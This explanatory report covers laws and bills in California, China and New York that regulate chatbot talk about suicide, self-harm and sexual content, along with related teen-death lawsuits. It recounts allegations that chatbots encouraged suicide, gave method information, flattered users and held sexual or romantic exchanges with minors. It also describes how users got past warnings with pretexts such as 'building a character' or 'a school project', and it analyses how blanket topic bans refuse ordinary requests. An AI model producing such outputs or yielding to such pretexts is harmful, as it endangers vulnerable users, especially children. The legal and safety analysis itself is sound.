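# Regulating what AI chatbots may discuss: suicide, self-harm and sexual content

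## What content rules for chatbots are and why they were passed

Content rules for chatbots are laws and regulations on what an AI chatbot may discuss with users. Some are older, but since 2025 legislatures and regulators have passed a series of new ones on suicide, self-harm and sexual content, mostly to protect users under 18. The operator, the company that makes a chatbot available to users, must comply with them. In the United States, the rules usually apply to companion chatbots, defined as those that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. This definition clearly includes apps that offer artificial friends and partners. It may also include general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, because they can recall earlier chats and talk like a friend if a user wants one.

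Many teenagers use AI chatbots, though surveys disagree on how many. The North Dakota Legislative Council, in *Artificial Intelligence Impacts on Children* (2026), cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which 64% of 13- to 17-year-olds used them. Common Sense Media, a digital safety nonprofit, found that 72% of teens had tried a companion chatbot, according to the ABA Journal's *Just like a bad suitor, AI personalities can be dangerous*. Companion chatbots are a narrower category, so the higher figure suggests that the surveys defined chatbots differently. Minnesota's attorney general put weekly use of companion chatbots at 24% of teens and daily use at 11%. Those figures are probably a better guide to how many teens have something like a relationship with one.

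### Why older media rules fit badly

American internet law developed around posts that stay online. A social network cannot read every post before it appears, as a newspaper editor can with articles, but a person who objects to a post can ask the company to remove it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields a service from liability for what other people post on it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to have a process for removing intimate images published without the subject's consent.

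Rules like these are hard to apply to a chatbot's reply because no third party wrote it, it appears in a private window, and the user has already read it by the time anyone could complain.

A chatbot's reply does not exist until the user asks for it. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains how the reply is produced. During training, a language model receives incomplete stretches of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training process adjusts the model's internal connections after each wrong prediction, until its predictions resemble human writing. In use, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, the software picks one, and the cycle repeats until the reply ends. Operators usually leave some randomness in the pick, so the same question can get different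 answers. Each prediction also depends on the earlier conversation. A question that gets a hotline number in the third message may get a different answer in the three-hundredth, and OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken over long exchanges. An operator can therefore make a forbidden reply less likely but cannot review replies in advance to rule it out, which helps explain why so many of the new statutes ask for "reasonable measures" rather than perfect results.

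Operators shape replies at several points. After the initial training, people rate sample answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. A group of state attorneys general warned AI companies in a 2025 letter that this step can also teach a model to flatter users and agree with them, which is known as sycophancy. A 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, cited by the California committee, found that AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than human answers did. Operators also place standing instructions, which users do not see, before each conversation. These may set a persona or tell the model to offer a crisis line when suicide comes up. Many operators also run classifiers, separate models that score a message or conversation for a category such as self-harm and trigger a block, a notice or a human review if the score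 exceeds a set threshold. Classifiers miss some harmful messages and flag some harmless ones.

### Five kinds of rule

Lawmakers have tried several ways of writing a duty for a product that behaves like this. Their rules fall into five kinds.

- A topic ban forbids a chatbot to discuss a subject at all. California comes close to one for video games: a game's chatbot escapes the state's companion law, SB 243, only if it cannot discuss mental health or sexually explicit conduct.
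- A promotion ban allows discussion of a subject but forbids encouraging, glorifying or assisting the harmful act. New Hampshire made it a crime to use a chatbot platform to encourage a child towards imminent self-harm.
- A protocol duty obliges the operator to maintain a stated procedure for a kind of content. Georgia will require a protocol for replies to suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's life), with reasonable efforts to refer the user to a crisis service.
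- An age gate reserves content for users whom the operator has shown or estimated to be adults. A United States Senate bill, the Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act, would put companion chatbots as a whole behind one.
- A duty of care obliges the operator to assess foreseeable harms and reasonably reduce them, without a list of forbidden outputs. Vermont's Age-Appropriate Design Code places such a duty towards children on businesses that offer online products.

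The type of rule determines what counts as a breach. One bad reply can break a topic ban or a promotion ban, but an operator under a protocol duty may comply fully even if its chatbot produces something terrible, as long as the required procedure exists and runs. Under a duty of care, a breach depends on what the operator should have foreseen and what it did about it. Bans on particular outputs are easier to state than the other rules, but harder to meet because of how models generate text.

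Few statutes contain only one kind of rule, and most include duties unrelated to subject matter. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), written for the Future of Privacy Forum, sorts state and federal chatbot legislation into six groups. Two of them, age assurance (establishing a user's age) and content safety, determine what a chatbot may discuss and with whom. The other four cover disclosure that the user is talking to a machine, professional licensing, data protection, and liability.

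### Three deaths and what the families allege

Three deaths come up repeatedly in debates over these laws. The claims below about the chatbots' part in them are the families' allegations.

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users chat with bots that play characters. Her family allege that the bots manipulated her emotions, encouraged her isolation and engaged her in "hypersexual" conversations that would have led to a criminal investigation in any other setting.

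Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024 after confiding for months in a Character.AI bot that played Daenerys Targaryen, a *Game of Thrones* character. According to court documents described in the ABA Journal, he discussed his suicidal thoughts with the bot and it encouraged him. His mother, Megan Garcia, calls the relationship emotionally and sexually abusive, as Fortune (2025) reported when California passed its first chatbot law. A federal judge let her wrongful-death suit go ahead in May 2025. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI told the court that they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so no trial will test her allegations.

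The case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died in April 2025, did the most to widen the debate beyond companion apps, because he was using a general assistant. He started using ChatGPT for help with schoolwork. His parents allege that over months and thousands of interactions it became his "closest confidant" (Fortune, 2025, quoting the lawsuit). Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about methods. Tech Justice Law announced the suit as one over unsafe product design in *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025).

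The first four of the seven claims in the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) treat ChatGPT as a product that was badly designed or lacked proper warnings. The parents also argue that OpenAI had the means to prevent the harm. In a passage quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they allege that the company could identify and stop dangerous conversations, and already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material. They also allege that OpenAI had told the model to assume users had good intentions, and that this instruction overrode the safeguard that referred suicidal users to help.

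OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 answer, the company called the death devastating but argued that Adam had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT, that he got around its warnings by pretending he was building a character, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The two accounts do not entirely contradict each other, because a chatbot can repeatedly give out a hotline number and still produce the replies the parents describe.

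The chat logs in cases like these are evidence of what the software produced, but it is much harder to establish whether it caused a death, and the number of cases does not settle that. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people in a group that size would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect, and nobody has a good estimate of how many others chatbots have persuaded to get help. Tech Justice Law announced three more suits against OpenAI on 16 October 2026, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

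Even without settling causation, lawmakers could conclude that some replies were unacceptable from any product that children use, and they had other evidence on that narrower point. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a watchdog group, posed as 13-year-olds and questioned ChatGPT. It usually gave warnings, but once the researchers mentioned a presentation or a school project, it produced detailed plans for self-injury. It also wrote suicide letters to parents and friends with little prompting.

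### From lawsuits to statutes

On 9 December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Character Technologies and other AI companies. They represented 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to the list in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). California and Texas did not sign. Much of the letter concerns sycophantic and delusional outputs to users of any age, but the signatories also described harmful conversations with children. Their examples included bots with adult personas that pursued romantic relationships with children and simulated sexual activity, a bot that tried to convince a 12-year-old girl she was ready for a sexual encounter, and conversations supporting suicide on children's accounts.

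Their evidence is narrower than their tone suggests. For eight of their ten examples, they cited a single report by the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action on children's accounts at Character.AI. However, they added that many of their offices had received similar complaints.

In their letter, the state attorneys general made 16 demands and asked companies to commit by 16 January 2026. Three of the demands directly concern content. Companies should prevent unlawful outputs on children's accounts that encourage self-harm, grooming or secrecy from parents. They should publish a protocol on whether and when they will report worrying conversations to parents, mental health professionals or the police. They should also make violent and sexual content appropriate to the user's age. The letter created no new law, but the attorneys general warned that existing law on defective products, unfair business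 practices and children's privacy might already apply to the companies. Criminal law might also apply, since coercing someone into suicide is a crime in many states.

By then some legislatures had already acted. New York's companion law took effect in November 2025. California's SB 243 passed the Senate 33 to 3 and the Assembly 59 to 1, according to the office of its author, Senator Steve Padilla. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) listed it among the bills signed on 13 October. Newsom vetoed a tougher companion bill, AB 1064, which would have barred operators from offering minors companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit interactions. He promised to work on a successor. Common Sense Media, which had sponsored the vetoed bill, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure, but dropped the effort after child-safety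 groups objected to its content and the process.

The successor became SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*. OpenAI supported it while still defending the Raine suit, Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*. For operators that admit children, the new law replaces SB 243's few provisions on minors with a much longer set, including risk assessments before release and independent audits (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

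In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order urging Congress to override state AI laws that conflict with a light federal framework, but the order exempts child-safety laws. Brian McGinnis, a privacy lawyer, told the ABA Journal that he expected the order to push states towards narrow bills aimed at particular harms. Bills that limit what chatbots may discuss with minors are of this kind.

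The main regimes, in order of date:

- November 2025: New York's Artificial Intelligence Companion Models Law takes effect. Protocol duty.
- 1 January 2026: California's SB 243 takes effect. Protocol duty, with limits on sexual content for users the operator knows to be minors.
- 9 March 2026: Australia's online safety codes take effect for AI chatbots. Age gate.
- 15 July 2026: China's measures on human-like AI services take effect. Promotion ban and protocol duty.
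- 10 September 2026: Governor Newsom signs California's Adam's Law, with its main duties to follow on 1 July 2027. Age gate, duty of care, promotion ban and protocol duty.

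## Writing the rule on suicide and self-harm

A rule on this subject has to stop a chatbot from helping someone to die while still letting it talk about death. California's legislature has tried three wordings since 2025, and the Chinese government has tried a fourth. They differ in small but important ways, such as whether the rule forbids "encouraging" suicide or all "suicide content", and whether the operator must prevent a bad reply or only take reasonable measures against one.

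### SB 243 and the meaning of "suicide content"

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) prohibits operators from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator has a protocol for "preventing the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. The clause covers adults as well as children. The act does not define "suicide content", and lawyers can read the clause as a ban on the topic or as a duty to maintain a protocol.

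The phrase itself supports reading the rule as a topic ban, because a chatbot that explains the warning signs of suicide has arguably produced suicide content. From July 2027, operators must also report to the state each year on their protocols "to prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation". The bill's history supports the same reading. An earlier draft, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised, required a protocol for "addressing" suicidal ideation "expressed by a user", which was plainly a procedure for handling what users type. The final text is about what the chatbot writes, and a court would probably assume that the legislature intended to change the meaning.

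However, the operator's duty is to maintain a protocol, so a single reply about suicide does not by itself break the law. The required notice must name a suicide hotline or similar service, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on every mention of the subject. Operators must also report how they "detect, remove, and respond to" suicidal ideation by users, and it would be odd to require a response that could not mention the problem.

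The law's supporters gave conflicting descriptions of what it requires. After the signing, Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, said that the law would leave companion chatbots unable to talk about suicide with children or vulnerable people, which amounts to a topic ban. Her statement appears in *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, a release from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Elsewhere, the release describes the same clause as a protocol for "addressing" suicidal ideation, using the word that the legislature had taken out. Outside accounts also differed. SiliconANGLE's *California introduces new child safety law aimed at AI chatbots* (2025) reported that operators would have to try to stop their systems "encouraging or discussing" suicide, while the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* described a duty to maintain procedures.

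The protocol reading is probably the better one, since "maintains a protocol" describes what the operator has to do. But somebody still has to decide what the protocol should aim to prevent, which might be every mention of suicide or only dangerous material such as instructions and farewell letters. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, objected that nobody could tell what would count as a sufficient protocol, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025). The objection concerned the earlier draft, but the final text is no more specific. A cautious operator will lean towards banning the topic, because a person the chatbot turned away will find it harder to prove an injury in court than the family of a person it answered.

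### AB 1064 and the capability test

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064, which the legislature passed in the same session, avoided this problem by naming the harmful act. The bill, archived by AGORA as *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), said that an operator could not offer a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of behaviour. The first was encouraging the child to engage in self-harm, suicidal ideation, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating.

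The verb "encouraging" allows a chatbot to discuss suicide. The word "capable" causes trouble because it covers anything the product might do, however rarely, and the randomness in a language model's replies makes it hard to rule anything out. If conversations are independent and each has a small chance *p* of producing a reply that encourages suicide, the chance of at least one such reply in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is 63% over a million conversations and more than 99% over five million. These numbers are illustrative, but a popular service handles that many conversations quickly.

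Testing before release would not solve this problem for an operator. Even 300,000 test conversations without a failure would show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate was below about one in 100,000. A court might read "foreseeably" to excuse replies that no reasonable company would have expected, but an operator could hardly use that defence when the bill's own findings state that guardrails weaken in long conversations and that harmful replies become more likely over time.

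In a separate objection reproduced in Tosney's legislative analysis, *Governor's Veto* (2025), a coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that whether a reply encourages something depends on who reads it. Ordinary weight-loss advice may help most people but encourage harmful eating habits in someone who hasn't disclosed an eating disorder. The coalition could not see how a general-purpose model could comply without shutting out everyone under 18.

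Supporters answered part of this by arguing that the harms in the Raine and Garcia cases came from deliberate design choices, such as simulated affection and constant availability. If that is right, it makes sense to judge the design before a child uses it instead of waiting for a harmful reply. The bill also defined a product as a companion chatbot only if it did all three of the following: remembered users, asked unprompted questions about their feelings and sustained a dialogue on personal matters. An operator could perhaps have avoided the definition by removing one of those features for teenagers, and kept the rest of the service open to them.

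Governor Newsom sided with the opponents and vetoed the bill. In his veto message, he called the interactions it targeted "abhorrent" but wrote that its restrictions were so broad that it "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He argued that teenagers needed to learn to use AI safely and could not do so if the law kept them away from it. His worry was justified for any chatbot with all three features, though "total ban" overstates the effect on simpler ones. In Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*, the bill's sponsor blamed industry lobbying and promised to return with a stronger version in 2026.

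### The ballot measure and Adam's Law

Common Sense Media first tried to bypass the legislature by proposing a ballot initiative in autumn 2025 with provisions similar to the vetoed bill. In December, OpenAI proposed a rival initiative that largely repeated SB 243. Under both texts, the initiative with more votes would prevail. The two sponsors merged their initiatives in January 2026 (CalMatters, 2026). The joint measure kept age estimation, independent audits and limits on emotional manipulation. It dropped a ban on minors' use of chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk, a capability test of the kind Newsom had rejected.

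The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) would have rewritten SB 243's chapter of the state code. Padilla welcomed the agreement but wanted lawmakers to handle the subject, because a constitutional amendment would be hard to revise. A critic told LAist that later changes would need a two-thirds vote of the legislature, even if the technology produced new dangers within a year or two. Child-safety and civil society groups raised similar complaints, and the sponsors halted the campaign. Lawmakers then took up the measure's framework in two parallel bills, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). One, SB 1119, became Adam's Law.

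GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) has the final text of the bill. The bill's main clause on self-harm copies AB 1064's list almost word for word but replaces the test. Under the new test, an operator that admits children must take "reasonable measures to prevent" the chatbot from encouraging a child to engage in self-harm or suicidal ideation. It must also have a crisis protocol to reduce any "material risk" that the chatbot will generate a statement that "promotes" suicide or self-harm content.

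The legislature added those qualifiers late. According to the committee's summary, the June draft required "measures that prevent" encouragement, not "reasonable" measures, and a protocol against "any risk", not "material" risk. Some drafts also contained a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of harm to minors, as the bill history kept by CalMatters (2026) shows, but the final act does not. These changes made the duty depend less on results and more on effort. An operator can now comply even if its chatbot encourages a child to self-harm, provided that the operator took reasonable measures to prevent this. The changes reduce protection on paper, but they also make the rule possible to obey.

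The act also has a saving clause, which allows a chatbot to give a child "age-appropriate information or resources concerning abuse, neglect, bullying, or other unsafe circumstances". A child who asks whether a relative's behaviour is abuse should therefore get an answer.

The text still leaves some important cases open, most seriously information about suicide methods. If a chatbot described a method without urging anyone to use it, a lawyer could argue that it had neither "encouraged" nor "promoted" anything. It is strange that the self-harm clause does not mention such information, since the law is named after Adam Raine, whose parents allege that ChatGPT gave it to him. Other parts of the act probably cover it, because they require operators to assess and reasonably reduce foreseeable physical harm to children.

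The saving clause is also narrower than it looks. It does not name suicide or self-harm, so an operator has to argue that they count as "unsafe circumstances". It also applies only to its own paragraph, and Adam's Law keeps SB 243's protocol clause unchanged for users of every age. If a 15-year-old asks how to help a friend who cuts herself, Adam's Law seems to permit a useful answer, but the same answer may be "self-harm content" that SB 243 requires a protocol to prevent.

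Two other items on the act's list complicate supportive replies. The operator must take reasonable measures to keep a chatbot from trying to treat a child's mental health and from "encouraging reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support". A chatbot is presumably allowed to comfort a distressed teenager, but the act doesn't specify how much comfort counts as treatment or encourages reliance.

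### China's measures

Article 8 of the Chinese rules, which five government agencies issued in April 2026, is a direct prohibition. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) translates it as a ban on content that "encourages, glorifies, or implies self-harm or suicide". The ban protects users of all ages. It has no equivalent of "reasonable measures", so on its face a single forbidden reply is a breach, whatever precautions the provider took.

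"Encourages" and "glorifies" make this a ban on promotion. "Implies" could extend it much further, because a poem or a character's farewell can imply suicide without approving of it. The translations also differ on whether the content must cause harm. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's full Japanese translation, treats encouragement, glorification and hinting as examples of content that harms the user's physical health. The English summary in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists harm to health as a separate item. A provider could argue from the Japanese version that a sad but harmless story falls outside the ban, but the English summary offers less support for that argument.

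Article 8 goes further for minors and bars content that may lead them to imitate unsafe behaviour or experience extreme emotions, which is broad enough that it might cover much of the literature taught in schools.

The measures have no exception for information, but they exclude question-answering, workplace, educational and research services that do not involve continuing emotional interaction. A medical reference tool would normally be exempt, but a companion app answering the same question would not. Article 13 also makes total silence unlawful when a provider notices that a user is in extreme distress. The provider must have the chatbot produce calming replies and encourage the user to seek help, and must intervene more strongly if the user's life is in danger. Like Adam's Law, China's rule bans promoting suicide and self-harm and requires a response protocol, but its wording is stricter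 and it has fewer exceptions.

### Eight requests under four wordings

The table below applies each kind of wording separately to eight invented requests. To compare only the wording, it assumes every rule covers users of all ages. The promotion ban here covers assisting as well as encouraging and glorifying, and the protocol duty requires only a crisis referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The capability test applies to the whole product, so its column shows what each exchange could reveal about the chatbot.

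| Request | Topic ban | Capability test | Promotion ban | Protocol duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bereaved parent asks how to tell a younger child about a brother's suicide | Refused | No sign of encouragement | Answered | Answered, perhaps with an unneeded hotline notice |
| A student asks whether Hamlet is considering suicide in "To be, or not to be" | Refused | No sign of encouragement | Answered | Answered |
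| A nurse asks which medicines to keep away from a patient at risk | Refused | Unclear: the facts could help an attempt | Unclear, for the same reason | Answered |
| A novelist asks for a scene in which a character decides to die | Refused | A persuasive scene may count against the chatbot | Unclear: depends on whether the scene glorifies the death | Answered, perhaps with an unneeded hotline notice |
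| An adult asks who qualifies under an assisted-dying law | Probably refused | Unclear: an explanation may look like encouragement | Unclear: an explanation may look like assistance | Answered, perhaps with a hotline notice |
| A teenager writes that she wishes she would not wake up tomorrow | Refused | One encouraging reply shows the capability | Any reply that does not encourage her complies, even a change of subject | Referral, if the system recognises what she means |
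| Someone asks for a means of suicide | Refused | An answer may show the capability | Refused | Referral, but the chatbot may also answer |
| A user asks a role-played character to approve his plan to die | Refused | One approving reply shows the capability | Approval forbidden | Referral, but the character may also approve |

The topic ban gets the last two requests right and fails on the other six. It denies ordinary help to the parent, the student, the nurse, the novelist and the adult with a legal question because of a word in the question. The teenager fares worst, because the chatbot turns her away just after she has told it something she may not have told anyone else. An exception for crisis referrals would let the chatbot give her a phone number, but it still couldn't talk with her.

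The capability test rules out all eight requests, even though most of them are harmless. If the role-played character might approve the user's plan even once in several million attempts, the operator has to withdraw the chatbot from everyone, including the student. AB 1064 would have limited the withdrawal to minors, but the student and the teenager would still have lost access. They are among the people who most need a careful answer.

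A promotion ban handles the cases of the parent, the student and the role-played character well. It fails in the teenager's case because it forbids bad replies without requiring a good one. What it covers also depends heavily on its verbs. The version in the table includes "assisting", so it clearly covers the person who asks for means. The main self-harm clauses of Adam's Law and Article 8 have no such word, so a court would have to decide whether plain instructions "encourage" or "imply" suicide.

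The main attraction of a protocol duty is its leniency toward the first five requests. It fails on the request for means and on the role-played character, because an operator could show the hotline notice, let the chatbot produce the harmful reply underneath it and still comply. Whether it helps the teenager depends on the software, because she has not used the word "suicide" and a system that looks only for explicit statements will miss her.

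A promotion ban combined with a protocol duty covers most of these gaps, and California and China have both moved in that direction. The teenager gets a referral, and the character is barred from approving the plan. Two additions to the Californian text would help with the remaining gaps. One is an express ban on assisting a suicide, including by providing information about methods. The other is a saving clause that names grief, literature, health care, law and suicide prevention, and applies to both SB 243's protocol and Adam's Law.

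The wording of a rule cannot stop users from misdescribing themselves. A nurse may want the same facts as someone seeking a means of suicide, and a person who claims to be writing a novel may not be. A statute can make "assisting" unlawful, but the operator still has to work out from the conversation who is asking.

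## Writing the rule on sexual content

Rules on suicide depend mostly on verbs such as "encourage" and "promote", but in rules on sexual content the harder choice is the noun for the restricted material. The everyday word "pornography" covers material that American law treats in at least four different ways. Legislatures writing chatbot rules usually borrow one of these legal definitions, and several have chosen one that doesn't suit a chatbot or a child.

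### Four categories of sexual material

Some material is illegal for everyone. The main example is child sexual abuse material, which federal law (18 U.S.C. § 2256) defines as visual depictions only. The definition covers images of real children, computer-generated images that a viewer could not tell from real ones, and images altered to show an identifiable child. The section also lists the acts that count as "sexually explicit conduct", such as intercourse, masturbation and the lascivious exhibition of the genitals. A written story about child abuse falls outside the definition, although prosecutors can sometimes use obscenity law against it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act also makes it a crime to publish sexual images of real adults without their consent, including AI-made fakes like those produced with xAI's chatbot Grok. However, an image that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it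 may not count as published.

The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, even for adults, but the category is narrow. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene only if it meets three conditions. The average person, applying community standards, must find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient (roughly, unhealthy or shameful) interest in sex. The work must show or describe sexual conduct, as state law defines it, in a patently offensive way. It must also, as a whole, lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The Supreme Court held the same day, in *Kaplan v. California*, that words alone can be obscene. Prosecutors now rarely bring obscenity cases over ordinary commercial pornography.

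Material harmful to minors is a wider category than obscenity, which adults may have and minors may be denied. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a luncheonette owner who had sold two magazines to a 16-year-old boy, even though adults could legally buy them. Modern statutes usually combine *Ginsberg* with *Miller* by applying each part of the Miller test to minors. Under these statutes, a work is harmful to minors if it appeals to their prurient interest, is patently offensive for them, and lacks serious value for them.

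Everything else is lawful sexual or romantic text, including most romance novels, health leaflets, flirtation between fictional characters and much frank advice. A state that wants to keep a chatbot from giving such text to a 14-year-old cannot simply call it obscene.

### Tests built for finished works

Judges developed the Miller and Ginsberg tests for books, films and magazines, which have an author and an end. A chatbot conversation has no obvious "work" to take as a whole. Suppose a 15-year-old exchanges 400 messages with a chatbot over a month, mostly about algebra and a fantasy story, and 12 of the chatbot's replies are sexually explicit. If the work is a single reply, some of those 12 may be obscene. If it is the whole month's conversation, the explicit replies are only 3% of the messages, and much of the rest plainly has value. The operator also has to judge each reply before sending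 it, when there is not yet a whole conversation to examine.

The tests are even harder to apply because the user writes about half of the text. A child may type every explicit sentence while a role-played character only urges her to continue, so the chatbot's half could look harmless on its own. Obscenity law is about what a text depicts, but the greater danger to a child may be what the text persuades her to do. Grooming doesn't have to contain explicit language. A message telling a child that she is ready for sex, like the one in the state attorneys general's letter, may not depict anything.

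The value test also works oddly for language models, because a model can add plot and character to any scene in seconds, and each addition strengthens the argument that the scene has serious literary value.

Section 2256 avoids most of these difficulties because it lists acts and does not refer to community standards or artistic merit. But Congress wrote the list for images. It becomes very broad when a legislature applies it to words, and read literally, it could cover a biology lesson.

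### What SB 243 left out

California's SB 243 takes its definition of sexually explicit conduct from section 2256, and its rule mostly covers images. An operator that knows a user is a minor must take reasonable measures against two kinds of output. One is "visual material of sexually explicit conduct", and the other is a direct statement telling the minor to take part in such conduct.

Companion chatbots mostly produce text, so SB 243's provision on images doesn't cover most of their output. Its provision on direct statements covers little more than outright instructions. A character could describe a sexual encounter with the user at length, or work towards one through hints and leading questions, without directly stating that the minor should do anything. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots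 to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. SB 243 would have permitted nearly all of those conversations.

With SB 300, Senator Padilla tried to strengthen his own law. The bill replaced "visual" with "facilitating the exchange of" and removed the words "institute reasonable measures". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) explains that operators would have been liable for sexually explicit content whatever precautions they took. TechNet and two other industry groups called this "a de facto strict liability regime", because even a careful company could be sued over one explicit reply. The committee replied that, if so, this "raises significant questions about the safety of these products for minors".

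Both sides had a point about liability, but neither paid much attention to the bill's breadth. The bill removed the word "visual" and made no exception for education, so "material of sexually explicit conduct" might have covered a plain account of how people conceive a child. The Senate passed SB 300 by 38 votes to 0, but it stalled in the Assembly, where a member had it moved to the inactive file on 30 August 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026). The next day, the Senate gave final approval to Adam's Law, which deletes the clause that SB 300 would have amended, so SB 300 would have had little effect.

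### What Adam's Law catches and misses

The final text, as GovBuddy reproduces it, puts three new items on the list of things that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent:

- "engaging in obscene matter or sexual abuse material with a child user";
- depicting the child or anyone else engaging in such material, including in a sexual deepfake;
- "expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child".

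The act's drafting is untidy. It refers to "engaging in" matter, which is something people read or look at rather than do. It also defines "child sexual abuse material" but then uses "sexual abuse material" without defining it. The phrase "engaging in ... with" may still be useful, because it suits an exchange that a child and a chatbot write together.

The new clauses clearly improve on SB 243 in two ways. They cover obscene text, and the romance clause covers a chatbot that courts a child without explicit language. SB 243 had no rule against simulated romance.

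The romance clause was a late addition. It was not in the June draft, according to the summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A teachers' union, CFT, wanted a ban on simulating "emotional intimacy, affection, or friendship", and two children's groups asked for elements of New York's bill. The committee suggested that the bill's author consider aligning the two bills. The legislature accepted the ban on romance but not one on friendship.

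The weakness of Adam's Law is that it is a law for children but uses the adult standard of "obscene matter". The act takes this term from section 311 of the Penal Code, which is California's version of the Miller test. Section 313 defines "harmful matter", which depends on whether the material has serious value for minors. An explicit story that is not obscene for an adult therefore falls outside the clause even when the reader is 13. The legislature may have wanted the standard that was safest constitutionally, but using the wider category would not have been reckless, since the Supreme Court had upheld age checks for material harmful to minors in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025).

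For images, the wording of Adam's Law is weaker than that of SB 243, which covered any visual material of sexually explicit conduct without requiring proof that it was obscene. Adam's Law also drops the ban on telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct, without adding an equivalent. If a chatbot with the persona of a helpful friend urged a 13-year-old to sleep with her older boyfriend, none of the three items would apply, because the advice is not obscene and the chatbot expresses no romantic interest of its own.

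The act's general duty to reduce foreseeable harm may cover some of this, and California's criminal law forbids knowingly supplying harmful matter to a minor. But a family would find it much easier to rely on a clause that named the conduct.

### Six months without a clause

Adam's Law also seems to leave California's companion chatbot law with no specific rule on sexual content for minors for the first six months of 2027. Its first section deletes SB 243's provisions on minors and has no delayed start, so the deletion should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for California acts. The section with the new clauses on sexual content does not become operative until 1 July 2027.

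The special notices to minors, including the reminder every three hours to take a break, lapse at the same time, though the suicide protocol stays. The new section on determining users' ages also has no delayed start. Operators will apparently have to work out in January which users are children, but most of the new protections for those children will not begin until July.

Nothing in the act's official summary suggests that lawmakers intended this, and they could still fix it with an urgent bill. The practical effect will probably be small, because operators have little reason to remove their filters for half a year. Still, a child who received explicit images from a chatbot in March 2027 could not sue under SB 243's clause or the one that replaces it.

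### New York, Colorado and Australia

New York's stricter law takes effect on the day California's gap opens. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The law bars operators from giving minors a dozen kinds of "unsafe AI companion features". The last one listed in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is outputs that "are, describe, or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material".

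The word "describe" extends the rule to text without requiring anyone to prove obscenity. How much text it covers depends on which of Section 2256's two definitions of sexually explicit conduct the rule cites. The broad one includes any "actual or simulated" intercourse. The narrow one, which Congress wrote for computer-generated images, generally requires the conduct to be either a lascivious simulation or "graphic", meaning that a viewer can see part of the genitals or pubic area. The January draft of the bill, which the New York State Senate printed under the same title, cited the whole section, but the final law cites only the narrow definition.

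This change helps a chatbot that answers health questions, since a plain account of intercourse is not graphic. It also makes the clause awkward to apply to erotic text, because a reader does not see anything. A court would probably treat prose as graphic if it describes what a viewer would see. It could instead decide that the definition excludes prose altogether, but then the word "describe" would have almost no effect.

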